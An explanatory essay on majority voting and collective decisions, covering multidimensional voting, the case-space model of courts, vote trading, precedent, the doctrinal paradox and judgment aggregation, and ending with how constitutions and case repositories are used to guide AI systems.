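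The average loss is lowest, at 14.2, at the mean of the panel's ideal points, which is about (2.67, 2). Voting on strictness and spending separately leads to (2, 0), where the average loss is 18.7. Voting on their sum and difference leads to (3, 3), where the average loss is 15.3. The average loss at (4, 2) is 16. Efficiency, defined as the lowest possible loss divided by the actual loss, is 76 per cent for voting on strictness and spending and 93 per cent for voting on their sum and difference.

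Gershkov and colleagues' main results are for large groups whose members have Euclidean preferences and ideal points drawn independently from the same distribution. If knowing what a member wants on one dimension reveals nothing about what they want on the other, voting on the two dimensions separately is generally not the best choice, and even a slight rotation of the axes improves the outcome. This holds, for example, when the distribution of positions on each dimension has a single peak and is skewed, with the median between the peak and the mean.

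If the two dimensions also have the same distribution of ideal points, rotating the axes by 45 degrees is often a good choice. Suppose a large committee funds two similar hospitals. The amounts members want to give each hospital follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 million, so most want to give a small amount and a few want to give much more. With separate votes, each hospital gets the median, 0.69 million, for a total of 1.39 million. If the committee votes first on the total, it chooses 1.68 million and then divides the money equally. This is closer to the mean total of 2 million, and efficiency rises from 91 to 97 per cent. For this distribution, no other pair of perpendicular axes is more efficient.

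The new axes help because the hospitals are interchangeable. A voter is as likely to favour one hospital by a given amount as to favour the other by that amount, so the median and mean differences are both zero. Only the total can still be too high or too low.

Voting on the total does not always help. Suppose 40 per cent of members want to give a hospital nothing, 30 per cent 0.45 million and 30 per cent 1 million, again independently for each hospital. The median for each is 0.45 million, very close to the mean of 0.435 million. But the median total is 1 million, well above the mean total of 0.87 million, so separate votes are better.

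Gershkov and colleagues also show that majority voting is at least 50 per cent efficient under any distribution and any axes, meaning that the average loss is at most twice the minimum. If the two dimensions are independent and have the same log-concave distribution (a family that includes the normal, uniform and exponential distributions), voting on their sum and difference is at least 88 per cent efficient. As the number of dimensions grows, efficiency approaches 100 per cent with suitable axes. The group does not need to know the exact distribution for these results to hold, but losses must be measured by squared distance. The best axes also change if people care more about one dimension than the other.

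The US Congress made a change of this kind in 1974, when the Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act required it to vote on total spending first. Before that, it had voted on spending requests one at a time, and the total was their sum. The act passed almost unanimously, and many people expected it to reduce deficits. In Gershkov and colleagues' model, the new procedure can raise welfare, but it can also increase the total budget, as it does for the two hospitals.

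### Riker's objection

Members who know where each procedure leads will judge procedures by their results. On the hygiene panel, A and B prefer (2, 0) to (3, 3), so they would vote to keep the original axes even though the new ones would reduce the average loss. Majority votes between the three pairs of axes in the table would form a cycle, in which the first pair beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

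Riker (1980) argued in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions* that institutions are "congealed tastes", so if people choose them by majority vote, instability over policies becomes instability over institutions. Feld and Grofman found that with three voters the possible results always form a cycle unless there is a core, and they suspect the same of larger groups. A germaneness rule can therefore stabilize policy only if something else keeps the rule in place.

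Several things might make a group's rules hard to change. Groups often need more than a simple majority to change them. The old rules also tend to stay in force if no replacement wins, so a proposal must beat them directly. And trying to change the rules can be risky, because those in charge may punish the people behind a failed attempt.

Uncertainty also helps protect existing rules. Shepsle (2016), in *The Rules of the Game*, points out that a new rule will apply to decisions nobody can foresee. Even if members know that most of them would gain from a change, each may oppose it for fear of being among the losers. This argument is much stronger for a legislature that will use the same rules for hundreds of bills than for a panel choosing axes for a single decision, whose members can all work out the result in advance.

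But a group can also break its rules without formally changing them. In January 1890, Democrats in the US House of Representatives tried to block a vote by refusing to take part, which left too few votes for a quorum. The Speaker, Thomas Reed, told the clerk to count them as present. The standing rules did not provide for this, but a majority upheld Reed's decision, and the House added the practice to its rules two weeks later.

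Other violations leave the rule in place. When the House and Senate pass different versions of a bill, a joint committee negotiates a compromise, which must lie between the two versions. Shepsle explains that the committee can sometimes exceed this limit, for example by agreeing on a higher farm subsidy than either chamber approved. Neither chamber can amend the compromise, and a successful objection could defeat the whole bill, so members often let small violations pass. The rule therefore constrains the committee only to the extent that a majority will risk losing the bill to enforce it.

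## Can a panel make stable policy by deciding cases one at a time?

Voting on one dimension at a time can give a group a stable policy, but the result depends on how the group divides the policy into dimensions. Courts divide policy into much smaller pieces by deciding one dispute at a time, and their verdicts add up to a policy on, for example, police searches or asylum. Each vote is a choice between two outcomes, and majority rule is easiest to justify when there are only two options. If its members judge each case separately, a panel can have a stable policy no matter how many considerations bear on its cases.

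### Cases, verdicts and rules

Lewis Kornhauser and other theorists of courts developed a description of this process in the 1990s, now known as the *case-space model*. Cameron and Kornhauser (2017), in *What Courts Do ... And How To Model It*, explain its three parts:

- A *case* is a bundle of legally relevant facts, such as the speed of a car. The set of all possible cases is the *case space*, with one dimension for each kind of fact.
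- A *verdict* is one of two outcomes, such as guilty or not guilty. The court must choose one of them and cannot declare a tie.
- A *rule* assigns a verdict to every possible case. It divides the case space into cases decided one way and cases decided the other.

A speed limit is a simple rule on one dimension, since the verdict depends only on whether the speed is above the limit. Many rules need more dimensions. In an example from *Explaining legal inconsistency* (Duck-Mayr, 2022), whether the police may lawfully stop or arrest someone depends on how severe the restraint is and how strong their suspicion is.

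Each point in a case space is a case, and the policy is the whole division of the space. The model suits anyone who sorts cases by rules. Cameron and Kornhauser mention officials who assess applications and teachers who grade exams.

Suppose three judges rate the intrusiveness of police searches from 0 to 10, and the highest ratings they would allow are 3, 5 and 8. Only the first judge objects to a search rated 4, so the panel allows it. Two judges object to a search rated 6, so the panel forbids it. The panel's verdicts always match the middle judge's, by the same logic as Black's median voter theorem.

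### The implicit collegial rule

With two or more dimensions, there may be no judge who is always in the majority. Lax (2007), in *Constructing Legal Rules on Appellate Courts*, showed that a panel can still have a rule that reflects its majorities. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any possible case. Each member's own rule gives a verdict on it.
2. With two verdicts and an odd number of members, one verdict has a majority. There is no third verdict that could beat it.
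3. Repeat this for every possible case, so that each has exactly one majority verdict.
4. Something that gives exactly one verdict for every case is a rule.

This is the panel's *implicit collegial rule* ("collegial" in the legal sense of several judges deciding together). No majority wants to change the rule's verdict in any single case. This holds for any number of dimensions, whether or not the members' views are balanced.

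Suppose three moderators, Gail, Hal and Ivy, decide by majority vote whether to remove posts from a website. They score each post from 0 to 10 for harm (h) and for public interest (p), and they agree on the scores but not on what to do about them:

- Gail removes a post if h > 5.
- Hal removes a post if p < 5.
- Ivy removes a post if h − p > 2.

| Post (h, p) | Gail | Hal | Ivy | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
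| (6, 4.5) | remove | remove | keep | remove |
| (9, 6) | remove | keep | remove | remove |
| (4, 1) | keep | remove | remove | remove |
| (8, 7) | remove | keep | keep | keep |
| (3, 2) | keep | remove | keep | keep |

The panel removes a post that meets at least two of the three tests. Any post that meets Ivy's test also meets one of the others. If its public interest p is below 5, it meets Hal's. If p is 5 or more, its harm h must be above 7, so it meets Gail's. The panel therefore removes a post if h > 5 and p < 5, or if h − p > 2.

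No member holds this rule. Ivy's is the closest, and if posts were spread evenly over the two scales, Ivy would be outvoted on only 2 per cent of them, and Gail and Hal on 25 per cent each. The three only had to decide whether each post should stay, without agreeing on which dimension matters or how much harm a given amount of public interest can excuse.

The implicit rule keeps some of the consistency of the members' own rules. None of the three members would remove a post but keep one that was more harmful and no more interesting. The panel would not either, because everyone who voted to remove the first post would also vote to remove the second. Kornhauser and Sager (1986) had already argued that if each judge acts consistently from case to case, the court will too.

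But a consistent rule can be complicated. On a graph of harm and public interest, each moderator's rule has a straight border. The panel's border follows Ivy's except for a small triangular bulge, where Gail and Hal outvote Ivy. Putting such a rule into words, and giving reasons for it that a majority accepts, is a separate problem.

Moderators can only keep a post or remove it, so, unlike in the hygiene panel, nobody can split the majority with a third proposal. In effect, the moderators treat every possible post as a separate yes-or-no dimension, and their implicit rule combines the majority's choice on each one.

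### What the argument needs

The argument holds only when there are two possible verdicts. Suppose the moderators can also put a warning label on a post. For a particular post, Gail ranks the options remove, label, keep. Hal ranks them label, keep, remove. Ivy, who thinks labels attract attention, ranks them keep, remove, label. A majority now prefers removing the post to labelling it, labelling it to keeping it, and keeping it to removing it, which is Condorcet's paradox again.

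A third option does not make majority voting unstable if everyone sees it as a compromise between the other two, because preferences are then single-peaked. Courts face a similar issue when they choose a remedy for a winning plaintiff. If the judges only have to decide how much money to award, they can settle on the median judge's preferred amount. If they must also decide what the defendant has to do in future, the remedy has two dimensions and the majority may be unstable.

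Members must also have separable preferences across cases, or the panel's policy can depend on the order in which cases arrive. Suppose the moderators receive two similar posts, A and B. Judging each on its merits, a majority would remove A and keep B. But two of the three moderators care even more about treating the authors equally, so they will give the later post the same verdict as the earlier one. The panel therefore removes both posts if A arrives first and keeps both if B does.

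Finally, members must not trade votes across cases. Even with two verdicts and separable preferences, they may have good reason to.

### Why members might trade

The incentive to trade depends on how much each verdict matters. Ainsley, Carrubba and Vanberg (2021), in *The Future Matters*, work out how much a judge should dislike a rule from the cases the judge expects it to decide wrongly. They weight a wrong verdict in case c by how common such cases are, f(c), and by how much the judge minds the error, ℓ(c). On a single dimension, the total loss from a rule is ∫ ℓ(c) f(c) dc over the cases between that rule and the judge's own.

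Suppose a judge would allow searches rated up to 5 for intrusiveness and has to choose between limits of 3 and 6. If the police carry out ten searches a year rated between 3 and 5 and forty rated between 5 and 6, the limit of 3 would wrongly forbid ten searches in the judge's view, and the limit of 6 would wrongly allow forty. A judge who minds every error equally therefore prefers the limit of 3, even though 6 is closer to 5. If new technology changed how often the police use each kind of search, the judge might prefer the limit of 6. A court that votes on whole rules may therefore change its rule even though no judge has changed their view of any case.

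The implicit rule would stay the same, because the majority verdict on a search does not depend on how common such searches are. But the verdict also does not depend on how much each judge cares about the case, which makes vote trades attractive.

Suppose a moderator minds a wrong verdict more the further the post is from the limit in their own rule. The panel keeps a very harmful post of great public interest, at (10, 9), because only Gail wants to remove it. It also keeps a nearly harmless post of no public interest, at (1, 0), because only Hal wants to remove it. Gail loses 5 units when the panel keeps the first post and would lose 4 if it removed the second. Hal loses 5 units when the panel keeps the second post and would lose 4 if it removed the first. If Gail and Hal agree to remove both posts, each gains one unit, at Ivy's expense.

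No majority wants to remove either post alone, but a majority wants to remove both. So the implicit rule can lose a vote against another complete rule, even though no majority would change any single verdict.

### A trade that benefits everyone

Sometimes every member would gain from a trade. Suppose judges Jones, Kaur and Lee are deciding three cases. Jones is in the minority on case 1, Kaur on case 2 and Lee on case 3. Each judge values getting their way at 3 in the case where they are in the minority and at 1 in each of the other two.

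| Verdicts | Jones | Kaur | Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict in every case | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cases 1 and 2 reversed | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Case 1 reversed | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| All three reversed | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the majority decides each case, every judge wins the two cases they care least about, for a total of 2. If the panel reversed all three verdicts, every judge would win only the case they care most about, for a total of 3. The case-by-case result is therefore Pareto-dominated. Kadane's example has the same structure, with three spending measures that each pass but together leave everyone poorer.

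If the panel votes on all three cases as a package, the majority cycles return. Jones and Kaur prefer reversing cases 1 and 2 to the case-by-case result. Jones and Lee prefer reversing only case 1 to reversing both. Kaur and Lee prefer the case-by-case result to reversing only case 1. Everyone would be better off reversing all three than keeping the case-by-case result, but Jones and Kaur would leave Lee out and reverse only the first two.

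The panel has no stable package, because every possible package loses to some other. Every package except the case-by-case result contains a verdict that a majority would reverse on its own, and here the case-by-case result loses too.

The judges in this example want to trade because they care about some cases more than others. If Jones, Kaur and Lee cared equally about every case, no two of them could both gain from reversing majority verdicts. At most one judge is in the minority on any case, so a reversal that helped one partner would hurt the other equally. The case-by-case result would also be Pareto-efficient, because it would satisfy as many judges as possible in each case.

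On a five-member panel, members can gain from trading votes even when every case matters equally to them, because two members can be in the minority together. Suppose members 1 and 2 lose the first case, 2 and 3 lose the second, and 1 and 3 lose the third. These three members are a majority of the panel, and each loses two cases out of three, so they would all prefer to reverse all three verdicts.

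### The cost of dissent

Members can also influence one another within a single case. On many courts, a judge who disagrees with the majority can write a dissenting opinion. Writing one takes effort, can strain relations with colleagues, and gives the majority an argument to answer, so a judge who cares little about a case may go along with the others.

In *Decision-Making Under a Norm of Consensus*, Fischman (2007) models a three-judge panel in which a dissent places one burden on the dissenter and another on each judge in the majority. A judge in the minority who minds the verdict less than the burden of dissenting usually gives way. But the majority gives way if the judge in the minority feels strongly enough to dissent and both of the others would rather change their votes than face a dissent.

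Suppose the moderators are considering a post at (8, 6.5). Gail would lose 3 units from keeping it, while Hal would lose 1.5 from removing it and Ivy 0.5. If the dissenter loses 2.5 units from a dissent and each member of the majority loses 2, Gail's threat to dissent is credible, and Hal and Ivy would rather remove the post than have her dissent. The panel therefore removes it unanimously, even though Hal and Ivy wanted to keep it.

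The implicit collegial rule depends on whether dissents burden the majority. If they don't, the panel always adopts the majority's verdict, and the burden on dissenters only makes the panel look more united than it is.

Fischman used 1,892 asylum appeals, decided by the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit between 1992 and 2000, to estimate how far judges would compromise to avoid a dissent. A computer assigned judges to panels at random, so Fischman could estimate colleagues' influence by comparing how the same judge voted on different panels. To avoid a dissent, a judge in the minority would accept a verdict up to 1.71 units from their own position on the model's ideological scale, and judges in the majority would accept one up to 1.36 units away. Both distances exceed the 0.85 units between the median Democratic appointee and the median Republican appointee.

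The panels were unanimous in 95 per cent of the asylum cases, but Fischman estimates that all three judges initially agreed in only about 49 per cent. When the judges compromised, they settled on the minority's position roughly a third of the time. By these figures, the panel reached a verdict that only one judge had originally wanted in about 15 per cent of all the appeals.

Nobody observed the judges' initial views, so these estimates depend on the model. A later study of asylum appeals, *Estimating Preferences of Circuit Judges* (Fischman 2011), found that a model in which judges have reason to avoid dissents fits the votes substantially better than one in which they simply vote for the outcome they prefer. However, the effect on verdicts may not be general, because the evidence that the majority had reason to avoid dissents was much weaker in Fischman's data on 977 sex discrimination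 cases.

Reluctance to dissent makes verdicts depend on how strongly members feel, which simple majority voting does not, but it can also make verdicts less predictable. In Fischman's model, if no member cares enough to dissent and none minds giving way, whoever votes first decides the outcome. The panel can then decide two identical cases differently, so its verdicts no longer follow a single rule.

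Verdicts also vary when a court draws its panels from a larger group of judges. In the asylum data, the panel most favourable to applicants had an estimated 85 per cent chance of granting asylum, while more than 100 others had less than a 1 per cent chance. Even if each panel has a stable implicit rule, the court as a whole may have no consistent policy.

### Precedent as a trade

Many courts reduce this variation by following their own earlier decisions, a practice lawyers call *horizontal stare decisis*. This sometimes requires judges to reach verdicts they think are wrong. *Stare decisis and judicial log-rolls* (Cameron, Kornhauser and Parameswaran, 2019) explains why judges might do this voluntarily. In its model, judges who follow precedent give way in cases that matter less to them in return for getting their way in cases that matter more.

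Suppose a court has two judges, L and R, and one of them, chosen at random, decides each case. A number x describes the facts. L would find for the plaintiff whenever x is at least 0, and R only when x is at least 1, so they disagree about cases in between. A judge who disagrees with a verdict loses utility equal to the distance between x and that judge's own cut-off. L therefore loses three times as much from an unfavorable verdict at ¾ as from one at ¼, and the reverse is true for R.

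If cases at ¼ and ¾ are equally common, the judges can follow their own rules or agree on a shared cut-off at ½.

| Case | Deciding judge | L's loss, own rules | R's loss, own rules | L's loss, shared rule | R's loss, shared rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | L | 0 | ¾ | ¼ | 0 |
| ¼ | R | ¼ | 0 | ¼ | 0 |
| ¾ | L | 0 | ¼ | 0 | ¼ |
| ¾ | R | ¾ | 0 | 0 | ¼ |
| Average | | ¼ | ¼ | ⅛ | ⅛ |

Each judge gets the verdict they want half the time under either arrangement. But under the shared rule, each is overruled only in cases closer to their own cut-off, where a wrong verdict matters less to them, so their average loss falls by half. If every wrong verdict were equally bad, the shared rule would make neither judge better off.

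The agreement is hard to keep because whoever is deciding a case would do better, in that case, to follow their own rule. If both judges always do this, both are worse off than under the shared rule, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. They cannot pay each other or sign a binding contract, but they will decide more cases in future. Each could therefore follow the shared rule only as long as everyone has done so, and otherwise return to their own rule for good. A judge would then have to weigh the benefit of deciding one case their own way against the loss of all future cooperation.

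Giving way is hardest in a case right at the shared cut-off, because that case is the furthest from the judge's own cut-off of all those the agreement can require them to decide against their own view. Let c be the judge's loss from giving way in that case and g the average gain per case from cooperating. A judge who values the next case δ times as much as the current one will keep the agreement if δ is at least c / (c + g).

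For example, suppose cases are spread evenly and three-quarters of them fall in the disputed range between 0 and 1. For a shared cut-off at ½, c is ½ and g is 3/32, so the shared rule holds only if each judge values the next case at least 84 per cent as much as the current one.

The judges may still be able to make a partial agreement. They could both find for the defendant below ¼ and for the plaintiff above ¾, but follow their own rules in between. This gives them three-quarters of the gain from the shared rule, because it settles the disputes where one judge has much more at stake than the other. It also requires a smaller sacrifice from each judge, so δ needs to be only about 0.78. If δ is below about 0.73, no compromise can last.

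Cameron and colleagues suggest that this explains why some areas of law stay partly unsettled. In negligence law, for instance, juries can reasonably decide either way when conduct is neither clearly careless nor clearly careful.

The model also predicts that judges are more likely to keep to a shared rule when they disagree about a larger share of cases. If only a third of cases fell in the disputed range, instead of three-quarters, δ would have to be at least 0.92 to sustain the cut-off at ½. With fewer disputes, judges gain less from cooperating, so they have less to lose if cooperation collapses. The law should also be more settled in areas that produce frequent cases, because a judge who breaks the agreement soon faces the consequences.

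The model shows how respect for precedent could survive among judges who disagree, but other motives could have the same effect. Cameron and colleagues describe an earlier theory by Eric Rasmusen, in which judges follow their predecessors' precedents so that their successors will follow theirs. Judges may also believe they have a duty to treat like cases alike.

The trade is easier to sustain in this model than on many panels, because the model has only two factions and a single judge decides each case. When three factions vote together, any two can make a bargain that excludes the third. Jones, Kaur and Lee would each get 3 if they all gave way on the cases they care least about, but Jones and Kaur could get 4 each by trading only with each other. An agreement that benefits all three would also have to make such side deals unattractive.

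Judges who want to follow precedent also need to know what it requires. Cameron and colleagues note that legal scholars disagree about whether later judges must respect an earlier court's verdict, the rule it announced or the reasons it gave.

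## Should a panel also agree on reasons or a written rule?

A verdict settles one dispute, but judges who want to follow it later, or police officers who want to know whether their next search will be lawful, need some idea of the reasons behind it. Many courts therefore publish a written opinion with each verdict, explaining the decision and often announcing a rule for future cases. However, a panel that votes on its reasons can reach a different result from one that votes only on its verdict.

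### The doctrinal paradox

Suppose a plaintiff claims that a defendant broke a contract. By law, the defendant must pay damages if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Three judges hear the case.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Must the defendant pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | no | no |
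| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The defendant wins by two votes to one if the judges vote on the verdict, but loses if they vote on each issue and then apply the law, because one majority finds that the contract was valid and another finds that the defendant broke it. Kornhauser and Sager sketched this example in 1986 and developed it in 1993, as Mongin recounts in *The Present and Future of Judgement Aggregation Theory* (2018). They called the conflict the *doctrinal paradox*.

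Each judge's reasoning is consistent. Judges 2 and 3 both reject the claim, but for different reasons, and a majority votes against each one's reason. An opinion listing everything a majority believes would contradict itself, because it would state that the defendant broke a valid contract, that anyone who does so must pay, and that the defendant need not pay.

Adding issues can make the conflict worse. Suppose the law also requires the plaintiff to have suffered a loss, and each judge thinks a different one of the three requirements is unmet. Each requirement then passes by two votes to one, so a panel that votes on the issues makes the defendant pay, although all three judges think the defendant should win.

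Voting on the issues also gives judges a reason to misreport their views. In the original example, Judge 3 thinks the contract was valid. By voting that it was invalid, Judge 3 can change the majority on that issue and get the verdict they want.

Mongin notes that legal scholars have found no clear solution, though voting on the issues often attracts more sympathy because it gives the court a rationale. In 1993, Kornhauser and Sager proposed that the judges in such a case first debate and vote on which method to use, which they called a metavote. But if the judges think only about who should win, the metavote changes nothing, because Judges 2 and 3 will choose the method under which the defendant wins. The proposal helps only if judges are willing to choose a method on other grounds, such as how much guidance later courts will need.

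### When a group needs reasons

Some groups don't need to reconcile their members' reasons. Kornhauser and Sager, in *The Many as One*, describe three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa care about the food, and Jane cares about convenience. Patricia thinks the bistro has better food, while Lisa and Jane think the rib restaurant does. But the bistro is closer, so Jane votes for it and it wins two to one. If the friends had voted on their reasons instead, they would have decided that food matters most and that the rib restaurant has better food, but it would be odd to conclude that they should eat there.

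The friends are combining preferences, and nobody has to justify preferring a nearby restaurant. Kornhauser and Sager's *Unpacking the Court* (1986) contrasts preferences with judgments, which can be correct or incorrect. Three stewards at a horse race are making judgments when they vote on whether one jockey cut off another. If they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so each has a reason to think again. Kornhauser and Sager see courts as more like the stewards than the friends, which is why a court's reasons matter.

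The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a panel's reasons should decide its verdict. In his view, a group may impose a burden on its members only if it has committed itself to principles that require the burden and the members have had a chance to contest those principles. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called for a different kind of consistency, in which a court's outcomes over time fit a single set of principles, whatever reasons earlier judges gave.

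Kornhauser and Sager respond that a group cannot always make both its reasons and its outcomes consistent, as an ideal individual could. Anyone who demands only one kind of consistency therefore has to explain why that kind should take priority. In the contract case, Pettit's position has the uncomfortable consequence that the defendant must pay damages that two of the three judges think are not owed.

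### A general impossibility

In 2002, Pettit and the philosopher Christian List proved that the problem is general and also affects other ways of combining the judges' views. They considered groups that must accept or reject each of several connected propositions, including two propositions and the claim that both are true. No method that treats all members alike and all propositions alike can guarantee that the group's judgments are complete and consistent, even if every member's judgments are.

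Later theorists strengthened this result, and Mongin presents one version as the central theorem of the field that grew out of it, *judgment aggregation*. It concerns four conditions:

- Independence: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on what members think of that proposition.
- Monotonicity: if the group accepts a proposition, it still accepts it when more members do.
- Unanimity preservation: the group accepts anything that all its members accept.
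- Non-dictatorship: no single member's judgments always become the group's.

No method can meet all four conditions and always give complete, consistent judgments if a chain of inferences leads from any proposition on the list to any other, with the help of further propositions from the list. For example, "the contract was valid" leads to "the defendant must pay" given the law and the finding that the defendant broke the contract. If the propositions are less closely connected than this, some method can do both.

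The contract case meets the requirement if the judges also vote on what the law is. If they all take the law as given, the panel can always avoid a conflict between its reasons and its verdict by requiring all three judges to agree before it finds that the contract was valid, that the defendant broke it or that the defendant must pay. This works because all three agree that the defendant must pay exactly when all three agree that the contract was valid and that the defendant broke it. But the defendant then wins whenever even one judge has doubts, just as unanimity rules in a legislature protect the status quo.

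Majority cycles are a version of the same problem. Each of the three councillors choosing a use for the plot of land had consistent judgments, but the majority's judgments were inconsistent. Theorists have used this connection to derive Arrow's theorem from results about judgments.

A court can still choose which condition to give up. It can vote only on the issues and give up independence, since the verdict then no longer depends on how many judges support it. Or it can give up completeness by voting only on the verdict, which settles who won without taking a position on why. Case-by-case voting is stable partly because it requires so little agreement among the panel.

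### Rules that no judge holds

The judges in the contract case agree on the law but disagree about how it applies. On many panels, however, each judge has a different rule in mind, and the majority's verdicts together form an implicit collegial rule. Dimitri Landa and Jeffrey Lax examined such rules in articles published in 2008 and 2009. The second, *Legal Doctrine on Collegial Courts*, gives conditions under which the collegial rule is coherent, determinate or more complex than the members' own rules. It also relates these questions to the doctrinal paradox.

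These problems can arise with only three simple rules. Suppose one judge allows a police search only if there was a warrant, another only if the police had strong grounds for suspicion, and a third only if the search was brief. The panel allows any search that passes at least two of these tests. This rule is more complex than any judge's own, and under it each factor matters only when exactly one of the other two is present. No judge thinks any factor should work that way, so none of them can sincerely explain the rule.

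The panel could try to write its rule by voting on each factor. Two judges deny that a warrant is necessary, and two deny that it is sufficient. The votes on suspicion and brevity are the same. An opinion that reported only these six votes would be indeterminate, because the police could not tell from it what to do about a search that passes two tests.

Kornhauser and Sager drew a related distinction in 1986 between consistency and coherence. Consistent judges make a consistent court, but its body of law may be incoherent even if each judge's own views are coherent. Coherence also depends on whether the judges have compatible ideas of what makes law coherent. The three judges in the search example are consistent, but they share no account of what makes a search acceptable.

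### Bargaining over the opinion

In American appellate courts, one judge in the majority usually drafts the opinion and the others negotiate over the text or decline to join, rather than the panel voting on each factor. *Bargaining and Strategic Voting on Appellate Courts*, by Giri Parameswaran, Charles Cameron and Lewis Kornhauser (2021), models this process. In the model, the median judge determines the verdict, but the rule in the opinion is generally not the one that judge likes best. Judges may vote for a verdict they disagree with to influence the opinion.

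A panel can reach the verdict its middle judge wants but announce a limit that judge wouldn't choose, and that limit can depend on which case comes first. The three judges who rated searches for intrusiveness would allow ratings up to 3, 5 and 8. If the first case is a search rated 4, the judges with limits of 5 and 8 allow it and have to agree on a limit to announce. They might settle on 6, which the judge with a limit of 5 may prefer to having no majority opinion. If the first case is instead a search rated 6, the judges with limits of 3 and 5 forbid it and might settle on a limit of 4.

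| First case | Majority | Limit they might announce | A later search that the limit decides against the panel's majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| rated 4 | judges at 5 and 8 | 6 | one rated 5.5, which the limit allows |
| rated 6 | judges at 3 and 5 | 4 | one rated 4.5, which the limit forbids |

The median judge's view is the same in both rows, but the law depends on which search reached the court first. By Black's theorem, if all three judges could vote on the limit itself, 5 would beat every other limit. But this works only when rules vary along one dimension. If they differ in several ways, voting on complete rules can produce the same cycles as voting on packages of verdicts. A panel that insists on a shared written rule may therefore lose the stability it gains by voting on cases.

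Early cases also shape the law when judges are still learning. Steven Callander and Tom Clark's *Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World* (2017) models judges who do not know in advance which verdict is best for every set of facts. From each case they decide, they learn about cases with similar facts but less about distant ones. The court's knowledge, and the doctrine it builds on it, therefore depend on which disputes it has heard. This gives judges some reason to rule narrowly at first, since a broad rule also covers cases they know little about. However, narrow rulings mean that everyone else must wait longer to find out what the law is.

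### Agreeing on outcomes without a theory

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more general case for narrow rulings in the 1990s. He used the term *incompletely theorized agreement* for cases where people agree on an outcome, and perhaps on a modest reason for it, but not on any deeper principle. They might agree that an internet service should treat children differently from adults. Some may want to protect children from harm and others to support parents' authority, but they do not have to settle which matters more.

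Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, explains that Sunstein saw this as a way for people with different values to live together under the same law. Lawyers reach such agreements by analogy. They find an earlier case that resembles the new one, work out a low-level principle that explains the earlier verdict, and apply it. Judges 2 and 3 in the contract case agree on even less than Sunstein had in mind. They share a verdict but not even a low-level principle that explains it, so a later court would have almost nothing to reason from.

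Dworkin wanted judges to consider several theories that might explain the precedents, discard those that do not fit, and choose the one that shows the law in its best moral light. Otherwise, a judge could follow past practice without understanding its purpose.

Sunstein worried that a sufficiently general principle can justify almost anything. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld compulsory sterilization by appealing to the public welfare. Holmes used analogies, but according to Sunstein his decision rested on the general principle, which he never tested against more specific principles that could also have explained the earlier cases. This is a good argument for checking principles against cases, though judges with bad principles can also choose bad analogies.

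### Written principles for AI systems

Companies that train AI systems face a similar choice between general principles and decided cases. In *Constitutional AI*, a method from the AI company Anthropic, people write a list of principles called a constitution. A model criticizes and revises its own answers using these principles. A model then judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and those judgments help train the final system.

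Different models can apply the same principle differently. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) turned 56 principles from a 2023 constitution for Anthropic's model Claude into rules such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity". They used five openly available models to judge whether the AI's answers in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two, including one requiring answers to show "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was above 85 per cent.

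Courts use conventions of interpretation to limit such disagreement. For example, some judges keep to the literal text, while others ask what the law was meant to achieve. He et al. wrote 12 instructions based on such conventions and gave the five models one instruction at a time. They tested the five most contentious rules on 5,000 conversations. Disagreement was usually lower with an instruction than without one, but which instructions helped depended on the rule.

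Rewriting the rules had a larger effect. He and colleagues had one model redraft five rules that another model had judged differently under the 12 instructions. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all judgments agree and 1 when they split evenly between two answers.

| Original rule, shortened | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
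| Respect privacy, family and property | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and religion | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Most of the seven people who compared these versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But some of the agreement may come from the new version requiring less. The original first rule required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the new one only forbids promoting or condoning it. A soup recipe clearly passes the new rule, but it is unclear whether it passes the old one.

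He and colleagues tested each rule separately, so their results do not show whether majority judgments on different rules would conflict, as they do in the doctrinal paradox. Such conflicts can arise when people choose principles by vote. In a 2023 project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 US adults proposed and voted on principles for an AI system. The proposals included both that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations and that nobody should train it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The organizers filtered out many such conflicts, but some remained, such as that between being as helpful as possible and being safe.

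Anthropic has since moved away from a list of rules. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), Claude's current constitution favours good judgment over rigid rules and gives reasons for each of its values and rules. This approach may help a model handle cases nobody foresaw, but it also leaves more to interpretation.

### Precedents for AI systems

Researchers at the University of Washington have explored the use of precedents instead. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, proposed a four-step procedure for building a collection of cases, and began to apply it to requests for legal advice:

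1. Collect a small set of real questions. They gathered 33, many from an online legal forum.
2. Ask experts which facts matter. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kinds of answer would be appropriate. For a question from a company that sold data about players of its mobile games, the relevant facts included where the company operated and whether any players were children.
3. Have a language model write variations of each question that differ in one of these facts.
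4. Ask members of the public to correct the new questions and to rate five kinds of answer, from a refusal to specific advice, for appropriateness and possible harm.

An AI system could then consult the rated cases when it gets a new question. The paper proposes this and gives examples, but does not test whether the collection improves a system's answers.

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) compared decisions based on precedents with decisions based on written guidelines, a test they had first described in 2023. In the precedent condition, software found the 15 past cases whose text was most similar to the new one. A person or a language model marked which of them were relevant, and the most common outcome among the relevant cases became the decision. In the guideline condition, the person or model read the guidelines and decided directly.

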